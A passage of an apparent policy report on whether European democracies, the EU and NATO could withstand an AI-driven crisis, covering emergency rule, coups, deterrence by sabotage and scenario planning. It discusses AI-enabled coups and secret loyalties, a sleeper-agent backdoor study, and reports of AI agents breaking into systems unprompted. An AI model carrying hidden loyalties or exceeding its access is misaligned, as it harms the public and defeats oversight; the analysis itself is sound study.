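From then on, chancellors governed without a majority, using decrees signed by the president. In 1931 there were 44 emergency decrees and 34 ordinary laws, and in 1932 the Reichstag passed just five laws. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, which controlled the country's largest police force. By the time Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germans were used to government by decree. After the Reichstag building burned down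 in February, another decree under Article 48 suspended basic rights and let the police arrest opponents without charge. In March, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the Reichstag gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws alone.

Article 48 made this much easier, but it did not cause the political crisis. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so the parties loyal to the republic could not have formed a majority even if the president had stopped issuing decrees. Hindenburg and his advisers also preferred to rule without parliament.

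Later constitutions closed the gap that Hindenburg used. The French president may not dissolve the National Assembly while exercising powers under Article 16, and nobody may dissolve the German Bundestag during a state of defence. Most of Europe's democracies have also lasted far longer than the Weimar Republic's 14 years, and even those that emerged from communism are in their fourth decade. The interwar evidence therefore suggests that an AI-driven slump or a wave of cyberattacks is unlikely to destroy an established European democracy on its own. It is less reassuring about elected leaders who dismantle democracy slowly, as Hungary's did without anything like the Great Depression.

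### Hungary's six years, and the countries that stopped

Hungary declared a "state of danger", its term for this kind of emergency, over Covid-19 in March 2020 and remained under emergency rule for six years, except for a short break. In May 2022 Viktor Orbán's government replaced the pandemic with the war in Ukraine as the justification, after changing the constitution to allow it. The government then issued more than 170 decrees on that basis, according to *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). Some were almost impossible to connect to the war, according to the Slovak news report *Stav núdze sa v Maďarsku skončil, časť opatrení zakotvili do legislatívy* (Topky.sk).

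One decree of February 2026 ordered courts to drop cases about the "solidarity levy", a charge on richer municipalities. The Constitutional Court annulled those provisions on 6 May, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), but Orbán had already lost the election by then. The government had needed parliament's permission to override laws by decree. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, pointed out in February that this requirement meant little while the government held two thirds of the seats, according to Wahl's *Hungary* (2026).

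Other European countries gave up their Covid powers sooner.

| Country | Check on the powers | When they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Parliament had to approve each period of up to 15 days | May 2020, and April 2021 after a second emergency |
| Finland | Parliament reviewed the decrees | June 2020, and April 2021 after a second emergency |
| Spain | Parliament approved each extension, and the Constitutional Court later ruled parts unlawful | June 2020, and May 2021 after a second emergency |
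| France | Parliament set time limits by law | July 2022 |
| Hungary | Parliament, where the government held two thirds of the seats | May 2022, when the war emergency replaced them |

Hungary's written rules for emergencies were not dramatically weaker than those elsewhere. The bigger difference was that other governments depended on coalition partners, faced an opposition that might soon replace them, or expected to lose in court. By V-Dem's rating, Hungarian democracy had broken down two years before emergency rule began, so the emergency decrees can't have caused the breakdown. They did make the autocracy easier to run, but they did not prevent Orbán's defeat in April 2026.

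Ending the emergency was also messy. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had criticised rule by decree, but after his victory he asked the outgoing government to extend it until 31 May to give himself time to change the law. Instead, parliament passed a law on 9 May that made some of the decrees permanent, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary 6 year state of emergency ends*. These included fuel price caps and delayed loan payments for farmers, so keeping them was little cause for concern. The emergency lapsed a few days later.

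In July, Magyar's own two-thirds majority amended the constitution to remove the president immediately and end the terms of four Constitutional Court judges. The amendment also restored the court's full jurisdiction. Repairing a captured state seems to require some of the same concentrated power that was used to capture it, and a less scrupulous government could cite that use of power as a precedent.

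### Why seizing power takes so many people

In March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The elected government fled, and the army leadership refused to fire on the rebels. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers stopped trains, power and newspapers in a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

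Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build on this kind of history in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials, some of whom refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. If AI could do the work of all these people, a leader would need far fewer accomplices.

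Suppose a coup plot needs 100 people to cooperate, and each decides independently, with a 98% chance of cooperating. The chance that all of them cooperate is only about 13%. If AI replaces 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is about 90%. Real coups can survive some refusals, and people tend to refuse together once they see others do so, but needing fewer participants would still help the plotters.

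Davidson and colleagues describe three factors that would make such a seizure of power more likely. They worry most about the heads of leading AI companies and of the governments that host them. No EU country is likely to build a frontier model soon, so each factor takes a different form in the EU.

The first is AI that obeys one leader instead of the law. A prime minister could install AI systems in the tax office, the prosecution service and the police that take instructions only from the prime minister's office. A tax inspector told to audit a list of opposition donors may ask why or call a journalist, while an AI system might just start the audits. People in public institutions resisted even in Orbán's Hungary, where in 2025 the National Judicial Council, a body of judges, blocked decisions by the head of court administration on judicial appointments and transfers.

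A supplier can refuse to adapt a model for such work or cut off access, which is an obstacle for European leaders who buy AI but not for Davidson's company bosses. Open-weight models remove this obstacle, since a government can retrain them on its own computers without a supplier's permission. Europe needs independence to resist American pressure, but that independence would also remove an outside check on its own leaders. Armies are further from automation than tax offices, so a European leader who wanted to use force would still need soldiers for some time.

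The second risk is a secret loyalty, where somebody trains an AI system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared and then do harm. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment used simple triggers, and nobody has shown that a model can secretly pursue a political plan for years. But European states buy models that others trained, and they usually can't inspect the training.

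If an AI model used in a European ministry had a secret loyalty, it would more likely be to the supplier, the supplier's home government or a rogue employee than to a local politician. The model might leak negotiating positions or favour one contractor, which would give outsiders influence over a state whose elections and courts still looked normal. Checking its work with a model from another supplier would help, unless both models had the same hidden flaw.

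The third risk is exclusive access to capabilities that help in a coup, such as hacking, planning or weapons design. A European leader is unlikely to have a better model than Washington, but only needs a better one than opponents at home have to defeat them. If Washington offered a restricted model such as Mythos 5 to a European country's intelligence service but to nobody else there, the opposition, the courts and the press could not use it to detect surveillance or find flaws in their own systems. Washington could also give access to a government it liked and withhold it from that government's successor.

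### Reasons to doubt the coup argument

The plotters would need AI that works reliably for weeks in confusing conditions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal without anyone telling them to, which suggests that developers don't yet control their systems well enough for a careful conspiracy. A dictator might not last long if his prosecutors and drones misunderstood instructions. This objection would weaken if developers learned to control their systems reliably, which many are trying to do for good reasons.

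People are also still needed to repair power lines, deliver fuel and staff the data centres, and they could stop work, as German workers did in 1920. Robots might eventually replace them, but much later than software replaces office workers.

AI might even make coups harder. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and want several parties to check that they do. Unlike an official, such a system could not be swayed by threats to its family or the promise of a promotion. But it would still have to know what the law requires when a court and a president disagree, and constitutional crises tend to start with such disputes. In Romania in 2024, for example, a system told to follow the highest lawful authority would have had to accept a court's confirmation of an election and then the same court's annulment of it four days later.

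Europe's recent history also suggests a less dramatic danger, a gradual takeover by an elected leader. Orbán won elections, changed the rules and appointed allies, so he didn't need to replace disobedient soldiers. AI would help a leader like him mainly by making surveillance, selective audits and propaganda cheaper. A gradual takeover requires much less advanced AI than a coup does, but it also gives voters and courts more chances to stop it.

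### When a state needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence without anyone seizing power, and without hostile AI or any single breakthrough. States have had practical reasons to listen to their citizens, because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over most of these roles, a government can neglect its citizens with fewer consequences. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers to a cheaper rival, and a ministry that insists on human decisions falls behind. Each therefore has a good reason to replace people with AI, even though these choices together reduce people's influence.

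Losses in one area can add to losses in another. People who earn less can pay for fewer newspapers, unions and campaigns, while companies that profit from automation can lobby for rules that encourage more of it. A general strike like the one in 1920 would achieve little if AI ran most ministries, banks and railways.

Oil states offer a rough comparison, since they can fund themselves without taxing their people much. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 when they followed individual countries over time and found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

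The comparison with oil also fits most of Europe badly, because the AI companies would be foreign. In the earlier example of AI layoffs, taxes on wages brought in a fifth of GDP. A European government could ignore its workers only if something else brought in as much, and the profits of American AI companies largely escape European taxes. Europeans might lose their power to strike while their governments still depended on their taxes. Those governments would also depend more on foreign suppliers, and might put the suppliers' interests ahead of their citizens'.

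*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Societies might well interrupt that progress. Mass layoffs would produce protests and angry voters long before the state stopped needing people, and those voters could elect a party that taxed or restricted AI. Such a revolt would have to come early enough, and in enough countries, to keep competition from moving the work elsewhere.

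Another difficulty is that states already listen to people they don't need. Pensioners rarely work or serve in the army, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet few European governments dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. If elections stay fair, citizens can keep a lot of power after their labour has lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections stay fair partly because people can strike, protest or refuse orders in response to a rigged vote. Pensioners have always had workers around them who could do this on their behalf.

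Courts and citizens can usually tell when a coup is happening and who is behind it, so they know what to resist. Gradual disempowerment might never show up in V-Dem's democracy ratings, because voters would still choose freely between parties, even if those parties could change very little. This makes it hard to notice, and it also makes the claim that it is happening hard to disprove. It would probably take decades, so it would not be a sudden emergency.

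### Emergency rule in Brussels

The EU has no president who could declare an emergency as Hindenburg did. Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, argues in *Politics of Last Resort* (2019) that it governs by emergency anyway. National leaders, central bankers and officials each depart from normal procedure and say they have no choice. Decisions move to informal meetings and improvised bodies, and voters can't easily tell whom to hold responsible.

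In August 2011, the European Central Bank sent the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, a confidential letter calling for spending cuts and looser rules on dismissing workers. Days later it began buying Italian bonds. The purchases may have prevented a much worse crisis, but Italians had not voted to let a central bank set out their government's programme.

In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen thinks that what happens to emergency powers after a crisis depends largely on who wins the public argument about whether the measures were proportionate. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the World Health Organization advised people against travelling to affected areas, although it had no clear legal authority to do so. Its members liked the result and wrote similar powers into new rules two years later. After the swine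 flu pandemic of 2009 turned out mild, critics accused the organisation of exaggerating the danger and hiding its advisers' links to drug companies, and it had to accept more scrutiny. In the euro crisis, supporters of the new powers mostly won the argument, and temporary rescue arrangements became permanent institutions.

An AI-driven crisis would put the EU in the same position. If an American cut-off left hospitals and grid operators without the models they rely on, the Council could use Article 122 to reserve computing capacity in Europe for them. It could do this perhaps within days and without a vote in the European Parliament, while the normal procedure usually takes more than a year. The EU would look unable to protect people if the Council waited, but if it acted, companies that lost their capacity could say that ministers had taken it in a closed meeting. Nationalist parties would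 probably repeat the charge long after the hospitals were working again.

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested a partial solution for national emergencies in 2004. Parliament could approve a short emergency by simple majority, but would need 60% for the first extension, then 70%, then 80%. This would let a government act at once but require it to win over more of its opponents with each extension. Orbán's coalition held 135 of 199 seats after the 2022 election, enough for two thirds but five short of 70%. Under Ackerman's rule, his war emergency would have needed opposition votes within months.

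The EU could do something similar without changing its treaties. The Council could make every emergency regulation on AI expire after a few months, and the Commission could propose an ordinary law on the day the regulation was adopted, so that Parliament could start work on it immediately. Ministers would still have to make the first decisions with poor information and little debate. If Parliament and the Council then failed to agree in time, the measures would lapse, even if hospitals still needed them.

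## Would alliances and international institutions hold?

A European government could survive an AI-driven crisis at home and still lose the alliances that protect it. If the United States moved far ahead of everyone else in AI within a year or two, its allies might stop believing that it needed them or would fight for them. China might attack before the American lead became permanent. Events might also move too fast for NATO and other bodies that act only when every member agrees.

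*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) argues that Europe is unprepared for such a shift in power. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published the report in December. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful mental work, plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Juijn and Michiel Bakker later co-wrote *Europe 2031*, so the two works are not independent evidence.

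The report is much more cautious than the story, though. It cites both the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 1.1% to 1.6% to GDP over ten years and forecasts of growth above 10% a year. It also points out that new weapons have rarely overturned a military balance suddenly. But governments act on what they expect, so fear of a decisive AI lead could damage an alliance even if nobody gained one.

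### Would the leader still need its allies?

The United States gets bases, troops and political support from its alliances, and its allies get protection. AI could make the allies' contributions less valuable, for example if autonomous drones replaced allied soldiers. An ally that expected this might build its own nuclear weapons or seek a separate deal with China, which would give Washington a better reason to leave. The alliance could break up this way even if neither side wanted it to.

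Negele and colleagues argue that even NATO allies can lose access to a technology once the US government considers it strategically critical. They cite rules the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most EU countries, including Poland and the Baltic states, but not to Germany or the Netherlands. The Trump administration withdrew the rules that May.

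AI might also make American protection more believable, because a president could defend Lithuania with machines and risk fewer American lives than by sending soldiers. The United States would still need things that AI can't quickly replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and airfields near the Middle East.

The historical record on alliances is better than it looks. In 2000, the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell found that states had kept their alliance commitments about 75% of the time when war triggered them between 1816 and 1944. In 2018, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used data up to 2003 and found a rate of only 50%, which fell from 66% before 1945 to 22% afterward.

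That 22% is not the chance that NATO would defend Estonia, because aggressors prefer victims whose allies will probably stay away, so the firmest alliances rarely face a test. If 80 of 100 alliances were reliable but aggressors attacked only countries in the other 20, the record would consist mostly of broken promises. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, used the same reasoning on 2 December 2026, when he said that Russia had never invaded a NATO country because it knew the response would be devastating, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.com.

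An alliance can therefore fail through doubt alone. If Moscow stopped believing in the American guarantee, it might attack before any ally had broken a promise. Leeds also found in a 2003 study that states were more likely to break their commitments if their power or political system had changed since they signed. A sudden AI lead would be a large change in power.

### NATO at the end of 2026

In June 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticised the allies in Brussels and opened a six-month review of American forces in Europe, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside* (2026). About 86,000 American troops were in European NATO countries in March. Officials first discussed withdrawing around 25,000. By late November the allies expected a cut of about 5,000, mostly from Germany, and thought Poland might gain some troops, according to Fakti.bg's *US postpones decision on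 its troops in Europe until 2027* (2026). Under a plan known as "NATO 3.0", Washington wants Europeans to take over most of the continent's conventional defence while the US continues to provide nuclear deterrence.

President Trump has sent mixed signals about defending NATO. When a reporter asked him on 2 December whether he was committed to doing so under Article 5, he replied, "They know what has to happen." Around the same time, according to the Romanian report *De ce Pentagonul pune frână retragerii trupelor americane din Europa?* from Gândul, he assured Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, by phone that he stood by collective defence, and again promised a permanent American base.

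The quarrel over Greenland has also eased. An agreement of 22 September gives the United States wider rights to use bases and airspace there but leaves the island in the Kingdom of Denmark, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump: We discussed the future of US troops in Europe in detail* (2026).

The alliance is strained but still works. This report would count it as having failed if an ally came under armed attack and asked for help in vain, and that has not happened. AI has little to do with the strains, which come from arguments over money, American priorities in Asia and the war with Iran. During that war, several European governments restricted American aircraft's use of their bases. Those bases also give the United States a reason to stay. According to Gândul, which cites the French newspaper *Les Echos*, a former NATO adviser said American officers need them more than ever to supply forces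 off the Iranian coast. An AI lead would probably not change the American calculation unless it made such bases much less useful.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that expects to lose an AI race has a reason to stop the leader from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this incentive could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

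The argument starts from the danger that one state builds superintelligence. If that state keeps control of the system, it might develop weapons that its rivals can't counter, such as a way to track their nuclear submarines. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals have a motive to wreck the project in either case, and they have the means because data centres are fragile and hard to hide. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get at it. A government that seeks a monopoly must therefore expect sabotage, which should discourage it from trying.

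Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. They set out a ladder of escalation:

1. Spies learn what the rival project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
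4. Missiles destroy the same targets.
5. The attacker threatens the rival's other assets.

To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to state in advance what would provoke each step, develop better cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. Inspections would let rivals tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. They reject a voluntary pause because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance.

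### Is the standoff stable?

Critics cited by Negele and colleagues doubt that a state could effectively disable a rival's AI project. They add that it could take years, and perhaps some near-catastrophes, before rivals accepted that each could cripple the other. Until then, threats of sabotage might be more likely to start a conflict than to prevent one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic. It argues that deterrence could be useful if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looks imminent, but expects it only to slow AI progress, not to stop it for good. It also warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies, which almost everybody recommends, could therefore make MAIM riskier.

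Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in 2025 that states can't observe each other's progress well enough. As a rough illustration, suppose 5 of 100 suspicious projects are close to a decisive breakthrough. Intelligence agencies flag four of the five, but also wrongly flag about 10% of the others, which is nine or ten projects. About seven in ten flagged projects are then false alarms. A government that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit ones that weren't close to a breakthrough.

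The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because nuclear retaliation destroys the attacker's country, while sabotage usually destroys only some hardware and a few months of work. The developer may have copies of its model elsewhere and can start again. A government that risks sabotage has much less to lose than one that starts a nuclear war, so it has less reason to be careful.

American developers say openly that they are trying to automate AI research, and no state has publicly confirmed an attack on them for doing so. Rivals may think the threshold is still some way off, or the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues describe may not exist yet. They explain convincingly why a rival would be tempted to strike first, but are much less convincing about why the result would be calm.

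European countries could be drawn into a conflict between other powers. *Europe 2031* calls for data centres in Europe, which would be obvious targets if they trained or ran frontier models. If hackers quietly ruined an American company's training run in France, the allies would have to decide whether this counted as an attack on France.

### When every member has to agree

NATO can agree quickly when the facts are clear. On 12 September 2001, one day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the allies decided that Article 5 would apply if the attack had come from abroad. They confirmed that it had almost three weeks later, on 2 October, after American officials had shown them the evidence. Attributing an attack by AI agents could take longer still, since OpenAI needed about six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended to learn that its own agents were responsible.

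The allies can also disagree when they know who is responsible. Gândul reports that three Russian cruise missiles fell on Polish territory on 20 November 2026. Poland then asked to be able to shoot down missiles and drones over Ukraine if they threatened Polish territory, and Rutte confirmed that the 32 allies had no consensus on this. Polish officials have since said that if Russia attacked a Baltic state, Poland would be ready to intervene without waiting for NATO to invoke Article 5. That might save the Baltic states, but Poland would have made the crucial decision outside NATO's council.

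The EU has similar ways around a deadlock. Negele and colleagues describe how Hungary vetoed €18 billion in aid for Ukraine in 2022, which delayed the money and forced the other governments to raise it another way. Such workarounds are adequate when a few weeks make little difference, but an AI-driven crisis might not allow that much time.

Their remedy is an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former ECB president. The president of the European Commission would order it from a senior political figure with technical credibility and present it to heads of government. Among other things, it would cover what should trigger faster decision-making, such as AI that works alone on month-long tasks, widespread job losses or a credible demonstration of catastrophic misuse. It would also cover which capabilities Europe must control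 itself and which it can safely buy.

Agreeing on triggers in advance is a good idea, because ministers can argue about them calmly and don't yet know which country will benefit. But governments would need people who can recognise a trigger, and some European countries are better equipped for this than others. The executive summary, which the Centre for Future Generations published separately, says that Germany takes no part in key international forums on AI safety.

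A report also changes little unless governments act on it. By September 2025, a year after Draghi delivered his, the EU had fully carried out only about 11% of his recommendations, according to a count by the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank. Negele and colleagues want their report within six months, which may be too slow. If the Commission had ordered it on the day they proposed it, it would have appeared in mid-June 2026, just after Washington cut off Fable 5.

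### How international organisations die

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of international organizations* (2020) that more than a third of the roughly 560 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist. Her follow-up, *What kills international organisations?* (2021), identified outside shocks, such as wars, as a leading immediate cause. Organisations that were new, had few members or lacked strong central structures were the most likely to die.

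NATO, the EU and the UN are old, large and centralised, so on this evidence they should be likely to survive. But the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, had lasted 36 years when its members dissolved it in 1991. Most of their communist governments had fallen less than two years earlier, and the members no longer shared the alliance's purpose. If AI led the United States to decide it no longer needed European allies, NATO's staff and headquarters would not keep the alliance together.

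States more often ignore an organisation than dissolve it. Japan defied the League of Nations over Manchuria in the early 1930s, and Italy did so over Ethiopia a few years later. The League formally existed until 1946, but by then it had been powerless for about a decade.

Julia Gray, another political scientist, tried to measure this in 2018. Of the international economic organisations she studied, about 52% were working, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were "zombies", which kept operating but made no progress towards their goals. Counting only dissolved organisations therefore misses most of the failures.

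In an AI-driven crisis, alliances and international institutions are likely to lose influence without formally breaking up. NATO's council might keep meeting while Poland, the Baltic states and the Nordic countries settled their defence among themselves. The UN might keep holding debates on AI while the United States and China made the rules. No country would have to leave either organisation, and it could take years to see that the organisations no longer mattered.

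### Who was in the room?

The diplomacy of 2026 shows how far this has already happened in AI.

| Talks | European participants |
|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI, from September | None |
| UN Security Council briefing by AI company heads, 23 September | France and the UK (with vetoes), Denmark, Greece and Latvia |
| White House accord with AI companies, 29 September | None |
| G20 summit in Miami, mid-December | France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the EU, plus Poland at America's invitation |

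The most important of these talks is between the United States and China. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording".

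The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could reduce the danger of a strike based on a misunderstanding. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington could say so before Beijing took it for an attack. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments must first make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government, so a channel between governments would not have helped much.

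By November the plans were a little more specific. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of a group of Pacific economies that has no EU members. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, describes Xi's position more broadly, saying he wants AI always to remain under human control.

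The United States and China are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing protested. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug alongside unresolved disputes over chips and export controls. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, said after the September summit that its modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

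This is mostly good news for Europe, because a war between the two powers would be far worse than being left out of their talks. But the two powers may also settle matters that affect Europeans without consulting them, such as which models European companies may release. Europe is in this position in the Unstable Pause scenario.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

Some of the pressure for restraint has come from AI companies. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Eleven days later, the two briefed the UN Security Council on the risks, the Associated Press reported.

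EU members and the United Kingdom held five of the UN Security Council's fifteen seats, so Europe was far better represented there than in the US–China dialogue. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and each will block any restrictions it opposes on its own AI developers. The council can publicize a warning widely and approve a deal that Washington and Beijing have already made.

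Washington's own response was the accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement in which six American companies promised internal controls and an outside auditor. No court can enforce it. Trump had said a few days earlier that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November, Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The calls for a slower pace had not stopped the next model, since by 1 December AISI was reporting on what OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

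If American companies slowed down together, China would have less reason to fear a sudden decisive advantage. It would also have a chance to catch up, so a slower pace probably won't last unless China slows down too. European governments can support a deal that includes China, but they have no leading developer whose restraint they could offer in exchange.

### Could middle powers act together?

In January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together or have others decide for them. A month earlier, Negele and colleagues had similarly proposed that Europe work with "AI bridge powers", such as the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, which have advanced technology but no secure access to frontier AI. Together these countries could share data centres, pool their bargaining power over chips and agree on common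 positions.

When Washington cut off access to Fable 5 that June, London, Brussels and Paris each responded separately. Canada has joined the EU's SAFE scheme for defence loans, which shows that a partnership between allies is possible, but the scheme covers weapons, not access to AI.

The United States is also courting the same countries. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI and chip supply chains, which Japan, South Korea and the UK signed. A government that hopes for favourable treatment inside an American group has less reason to join one that bargains against Washington.

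A coalition would have little compute to bargain with. According to Clemens Fuest, only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the United States and China, and the EU already has up to half of that. The coalition would have more bargaining power through the chip supply chain. Besides ASML's machines, Negele and colleagues list German optics and South Korean memory chips. Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processors. The United States could not easily replace all of these at once.

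South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on American protection against their neighbours at least as much as Poland does. They would join a coalition that confronts Washington only if they feared losing access to AI more than losing that protection, and in a crisis most of them probably wouldn't. A coalition that doesn't require such a confrontation has better prospects. Its members could test models together or buy computing capacity jointly, so that each has something to fall back on.

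Negele and colleagues also suggest that Europe could develop tools, built into chips, for checking whether the United States and China keep an agreement on AI. That would make Europe useful to talks it isn't part of. The two powers would first have to agree on something the tools can check, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The tools would be little help in checking the promise Bessent described in November, because they can't detect whether the officer who approved an attack had time to think about it.

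## How are crisis scenarios and exercises built, and what can they show?

Most warnings about a European collapse come from scenarios and exercises, because nobody has lived through an AI-driven crisis of the size they describe. How much to trust these scenarios and exercises depends on how people build them.

Both methods took shape in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation. Herman Kahn, a strategist there, wrote stories about how a nuclear war might start and took the word "scenario" from film-making. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues developed the scenario method at the oil company Shell. In one of their scenarios, oil-exporting countries raised prices sharply. When this happened in October 1973, Shell's managers had at least thought about it beforehand. Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to that success, though one success can't show how often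 scenarios help. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists recent work by RAND and Shell among the models for its own AI scenarios.

### Building a set of futures

A scenario team starts by choosing a question and a date. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) asks how AI might develop by 2030 in ways that matter to British policy. It leaves out any new action by the British government, because nobody can test a policy against a scenario that already includes it.

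Next, the team lists everything that could drive the outcome and picks out the factors that are both important and hard to predict. Important but predictable factors, such as the ageing of Europe's population, belong in every story. The first version, drawn up by the office in 2023 with more than 70 experts, had five of these "critical uncertainties". The new one has six, because the old list mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. Each has a scale from 1 to 5 covering plausible outcomes for 2030. The last column of the table gives the scores for Slow Burn, a story in which AI causes less disruption than people expected.

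| Uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 | Slow Burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI beats experts at nearly all mental work | 1 |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries control the best models | Many compete, and anyone can afford the best models | 3 |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe | AI does what people intend, and misuse is limited | 4 |
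| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks | AI runs through the whole economy with a lot of autonomy | 1 |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces them | 1 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict and broken supply chains | Rivals still compete but agree on common standards | 3 |

The team then combines the outcomes. In 2023, five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 update, the office rewrote all the stories and added one with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, partly to balance risks with opportunities.

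The office did not choose the five scenarios for their likelihood, and it gives no probabilities. In one of them, AI systems with hidden goals gain control over critical systems, but being one of five scenarios does not mean this has a 20% chance of happening.

Each combination then becomes a story in which one development leads to another. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but for different reasons. In Slow Burn, developers run short of computing power and good data after 2028. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce, so businesses switch to open-weight models that need less of it. The leading developers lose much of their value, and criminals get tools nearly as good as the best. Readers who doubt that scarce chips would favour open models therefore have reason to doubt the rest of the Open Frontier scenario.

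Planners can also look for warning signs that people would notice early in one scenario but not in the others. For Open Frontier, an obvious sign is a narrowing gap between open-weight and closed models, which AISI has found for hacking skills. But AI's hacking ability jumped in the same year, which doesn't look like the start of a slowdown. The office expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios, so planners can't tell from a single sign which one is coming true.

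### Choosing a policy without knowing the future

The last step is to test policies against all the scenarios. Suppose a ministry has to decide how to buy AI, and its staff score three options from 0 to 10 in three futures. An option's "regret" in a future is the gap between its score and the best score any option gets in that future. The scores here are invented.

| Option | Access stays open | Washington rations access | AI boom collapses | Largest regret |
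|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American supplier | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| New European data centres | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| American supplier plus a tested backup | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The backup avoids disaster in every scenario, though it is never the best choice. A ministry can pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret without estimating probabilities, which helps when nobody can agree on them. But it may pay a lot to insure against something very unlikely. If the ministry were 95% sure that access would stay open, the single supplier would score higher on average than the backup.

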